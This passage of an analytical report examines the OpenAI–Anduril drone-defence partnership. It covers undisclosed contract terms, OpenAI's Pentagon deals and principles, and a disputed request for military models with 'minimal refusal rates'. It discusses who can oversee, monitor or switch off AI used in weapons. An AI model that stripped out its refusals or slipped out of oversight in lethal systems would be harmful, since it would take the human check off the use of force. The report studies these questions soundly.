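A model that recommends a response falls between these cases. Schimpf's remark about "intelligent suggestions", in George and Schimpf's interview, suggests that this middle case is a real possibility.

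Altman told staff in February 2026 that OpenAI would not accept the use of its AI for autonomous lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI's published terms for the Pentagon contract prohibit using the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, by Shoker, who once led OpenAI's work on geopolitics, rightly emphasizes the word "direct". The word "autonomous" also matters, because a model could help direct an interceptor without breaking these terms if a person approves each launch. The terms belong to a different contract, so they show how OpenAI came to think about the problem, not what it had agreed with Anduril.

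A model that only informs people can still contribute to a death. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that a small vision model on board a drone can judge whether something is a target while the rest of the work happens in the cloud. A large model can therefore help a drone kill someone without being on board. In drone defence, the main danger is mistaken identity. If a model misidentifies a friendly helicopter as a hostile drone and the operator has fifteen seconds to respond, human approval may not be much of a check. Shoker notes that militaries are still developing ways to test for and reduce people's over-reliance on AI.

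Khlaaf has since put more weight on this problem. Writing about the later Pentagon negotiations, she argues that generative AI makes things up and is often only about 50% accurate, and that the attention to human oversight and company red lines distracts from this more basic flaw. She applies this argument to decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, so keeping a model in an advisory role would not satisfy her.

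That figure is hard to apply to the Anduril project because it describes generative AI broadly. A model trained on counter-drone records for one narrow job could do much better, at least until an enemy sent a drone unlike any in the records. But her concern is close to that of the OpenAI employees who thought the models too unreliable for the battlefield, and Anduril could test it by running a model on recorded attacks and counting the mistakes. A good result would ease these worries about reliability but not resolve Khlaaf's earlier objection, since an accurate description of an incoming drone is as useful to an advancing brigade as to a base under attack.

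## What was left unspecified, and what later records show

The unpublished contract would settle or at least narrow many of these arguments. The announcement and the later assurances leave out most of what an operator or a worried employee would want to know.

### The missing terms

- The companies did not disclose whether any funding came with the deal, according to Albon, and Defense One had no financial terms to report either. They also gave no end date and did not say whether either of them could do the same work with a competitor. A paid contract with a deadline would oblige OpenAI to deliver something, whereas an unpaid, open-ended one could lapse without anyone outside noticing.
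- They did not identify the models or explain how far they would adapt them. This matters because retraining can change which requests a model refuses as well as what it knows about drones.
- It is unclear who would hold the trained models and the data. News reports do not even agree on who would do the training, a job that The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with defense contractor Anduril for drone defense systems* gives to Anduril. Whoever keeps the finished model can copy it or put it into another product.
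- The companies did not say whether the models would run in the cloud or on equipment in the field. OpenAI can monitor and switch off a model on servers it controls, but probably not one on a computer inside a sentry tower.
- They promised to protect US and allied forces but named no customer, country or base. The rules of engagement and the number of friendly aircraft nearby vary from site to site, so a model that is safe to use at one base might not be at another.
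- They did not say who authorizes an interception, or whether that person approves each launch. Someone who approves each launch has a chance to catch a model's mistake, but someone who switched on an automatic mode an hour earlier does not.
- OpenAI promised defensive use only, without publishing a definition of "defensive". The company could therefore decide case by case whether an interceptor that travels with an attacking brigade counts.
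- The companies promised "robust oversight" and protocols, but did not name the overseer or say whether they would publish the protocols. Outsiders can't ask an unnamed overseer what it found.

Some of this secrecy is ordinary. Companies rarely publish their contracts with each other, and a list of bases with new drone defences would help anyone planning to attack bases without them. But it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing who does the oversight or what OpenAI means by "defensive".

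### Whether OpenAI's models reached Anduril's products

As of early December 2026, neither company seems to have said publicly that OpenAI delivered a model for Anduril's counter-drone products, that anyone tested one in them, or that troops used one. Neither seems to have announced an end to the deal. A secret project and an abandoned one would both leave this kind of record, so the silence is not evidence for either.

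Anduril won important counter-drone work in October 2025, when the Army chose it in a competition for fire control, the part of a defence system that works out how to hit a tracked object and with which weapon. The Army ran the competition with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and planned to keep refining the winning product with Anduril. The Army's own account of the selection, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025), is only a few sentences long and does not mention OpenAI.

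*Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* (ASDNews, 2025), an Anduril press release of 10 November, gives more detail on what seems to be the same award. Lattice would connect the Army's counter-drone sensors and weapons so that one operator could deal with several threats at once. In a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, Anduril took only hours to connect a sensor and a weapon it had not been told about beforehand, and its system then hit four targets out of four. This is a good result, but the sample is small. A system that hit only half the time would still hit all four targets in about one trial in sixteen.

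Neither the press release nor DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) mentions OpenAI. Anduril wrote that the system would merge sensor data and reduce the load on operators, which is close to two of the uses for OpenAI's models that the companies said in 2024 they planned to explore. But Lattice already combined sensor data without OpenAI, so the resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI contributed. The omission doesn't rule out a contribution either, because companies often leave software suppliers out of short press releases. A test report or a contract that lists OpenAI as a subcontractor would be much better evidence.

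Finding an OpenAI model in an Anduril product might reveal little about the partnership, because OpenAI has since released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre, summarises a WIRED report that the US military and its contractors were interested in these models for secure, offline use. Anduril could put one on a sentry tower without OpenAI's help.

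OpenAI also partnered with two other defence companies in a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (February 2026). People familiar with the project told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targeting. A later article, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), puts the prize at $100 million and names Applied Intuition as the leader of OpenAI's team.

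So if the Anduril deal had an exclusivity clause, it apparently did not bar OpenAI from all drone work with other firms. The account of the swarm project also shows that a few sentences are enough to describe what a model will and won't do. It separates the model's role from the weapon's more clearly than Anduril and OpenAI's announcement does, although its sources were anonymous and a badly translated order could still send armed drones to the wrong place.

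### OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI has disclosed more about its direct work for the Pentagon. On 27 February 2026 it agreed to put its models on the military's classified networks, and the next day it published excerpts from the contract. The excerpts refer to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

OpenAI wrote that the models would run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that the company runs and updates. It would not put the models on edge devices, where it thought they could be used for autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. On 2 March the company announced extra wording on domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The Anduril announcement, by contrast,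 includes the intelligence agencies among those who should get the best AI.

A cloud-only term would restrict drone defence less than some other weapons, because a base stays in one place and can have a fast, reliable data link. A model in a distant data centre could choose an interceptor and order the launch, at least until an enemy cut or jammed the link. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model at the edge, meaning on local hardware, which is convincing for a missile that may lose its connection in flight. Bloomberg Government notes more generally that cloud networks can run automated decision-making systems, although people can control those systems more easily and cut them off if something goes wrong.

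The contract's clause on autonomous weapons is also narrower than OpenAI's summary, which rules out using the system to direct them at all. The clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If Pentagon policy did not require human control of an interceptor that attacks only small drones, the clause would not stop a model from launching it.

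People can disagree about how much human control the policy requires. Bloomberg Government quotes it as calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an officer might reasonably think that a drone with nobody on board needs less judgment than a crewed aircraft. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the law and policy on autonomous weapons as they stood when the parties agreed it, so the Pentagon could not loosen the clause by rewriting its rules. It also expects its safeguards and cleared staff to prevent such uses even if the clause permits them. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, because the published excerpts don't describe how the safeguards would treat an order to launch an interceptor.

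OpenAI selected the excerpts. In March, The Intercept (2026) pointed out that neither the company nor the government was releasing the contract itself.

Still, OpenAI was able to publish where its models would run, who would control the safeguards, which agencies could not use the models and what would happen if the customer broke the rules, without revealing the position of a base or the range of a radar. OpenAI and Anduril could probably disclose the same kinds of terms. Readers cannot infer the Anduril terms from this comparison, since that deal is more than a year older and is with a weapons maker rather than a government department.

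OpenAI wrote in its post that it had at first held back from a contract for classified deployment because it did not feel that its safeguards and systems were ready. If it had those doubts in 2025, it very likely had them at the time of the Anduril deal in December 2024, which makes WIRED's account of an unclassified-only limit a bit more plausible.

OpenAI agreed to a looser arrangement for office work. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that the Pentagon wanted ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, its internal portal for AI tools, for "all lawful uses", meaning OpenAI could not add its own restrictions. The military's version launched in August 2026 for unclassified tasks such as planning and logistics, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Officials from both sides said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat.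 OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. The same objection would apply to a sentry tower in the desert, though a smaller model trained for one job would need less connectivity and computing power.

### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), posted on 8 July, OpenAI says a new set of principles applies to its "current and future" national security partnerships. That should include the Anduril partnership if it still exists, although the post does not mention Anduril.

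The principles give the fullest public account of OpenAI's position on weapons. OpenAI will not support systems that identify, select and attack targets on their own without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits that people have set. But it says appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must instead make informed decisions about the conditions, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time. The principles do not rule out work on targeting, but such work needs closer scrutiny as a system automates more of the process.

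For example, a commander at a base might authorize the defences to intercept any drone under 55 pounds that comes within two miles during the next eight hours. The system would then launch interceptors without further approval. The principles seem to permit this if the commander understands the risks and people can still manage the system while it runs. They also warn that reviewers may defer to a model's output or be unable to assess it properly.

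OpenAI may have held Anduril to a stricter rule. In a June 2026 statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as national security without appropriate human review. If that prohibition already applied in 2024, a person had to review decisions to intercept, at least high-stakes ones. It is unclear from the statement whether the commander's single approval in this example would count as review.

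The July principles also reject the distinction OpenAI relied on in December 2024. The company wrote that it does not think "a categorical distinction between offense and defense" is the right line, because the same capability can be either, depending on its purpose and context. Khlaaf made a similar objection to the Anduril deal. The principles don't cancel the promise of defensive use only, since OpenAI can accept tighter limits in one project than in its general principles. But anyone relying on that promise would now want to see it in the contract.

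The principles contain no ban on developing weapons, although OpenAI's usage policies had one when the partnership began. The usage policies are a separate document, so the omission does not mean that OpenAI has dropped the ban.

On the employees' point about authoritarian allies, OpenAI now acknowledges that some important allies may not fit a framework based on democracy. It says strategic alignment may count in their favour but should not decide the question alone, and that it will also consider human rights and the quality of oversight. This answer is more careful than the one its executives reportedly gave at the time, but the company still chooses the countries.

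OpenAI wrote that it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate body can meaningfully oversee their use. For riskier projects, it suggests audit logs and automated checks for misuse. OpenAI plans to build a body of precedents from its decisions, but it promises to share them "with the company", not with the public. It could therefore review the Anduril work under the new principles, or change its terms, without outsiders knowing.

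### The contract documents released in September 2026

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They cover the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

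The records include the kinds of terms that are missing for Anduril, such as a list of the sensitive information that the Pentagon could share with the labs, including test datasets and briefings on missions and threats. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 allows its engineers to work alongside combatant commands. The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section, but the heading at least shows that this contract has oversight terms, while readers have only the promise in the press release for the Anduril contract.

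The records also led to a dispute about how often a military model should refuse a request. A version of an OpenAI amendment describes "Mission Models" for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document seemed to be an early Pentagon draft, and that the department removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.

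The Pentagon's account changed. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days later said that it was not the final text. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and no page it received was labeled a draft. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted the amendment with that version number.

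One reason to take OpenAI's denial seriously is that it is specific and the final contract could easily disprove it. It also fits the company's February statement that it was not giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off". But neither side gave The Intercept the final version, and the government blacked out the matching section in the 27 February amendment.

Refusals could matter in drone defence too. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize drone strikes on enemy fighters. An operator could not rely on a model that also refused to say which of three incoming drones to stop first. Anduril might therefore have had reason to ask for fewer refusals, but there is no public evidence that it asked.

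The released records come from deals that OpenAI and the other labs made directly with the government at least seven months later, so they do not show the Anduril terms. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agency records, which would normally include a contract between two private companies only if an agency had obtained a copy. A request for the Pentagon's counter-drone contracts with Anduril might be more likely to turn up OpenAI's name, if Anduril had to list its suppliers, but the government could black out those pages as well.
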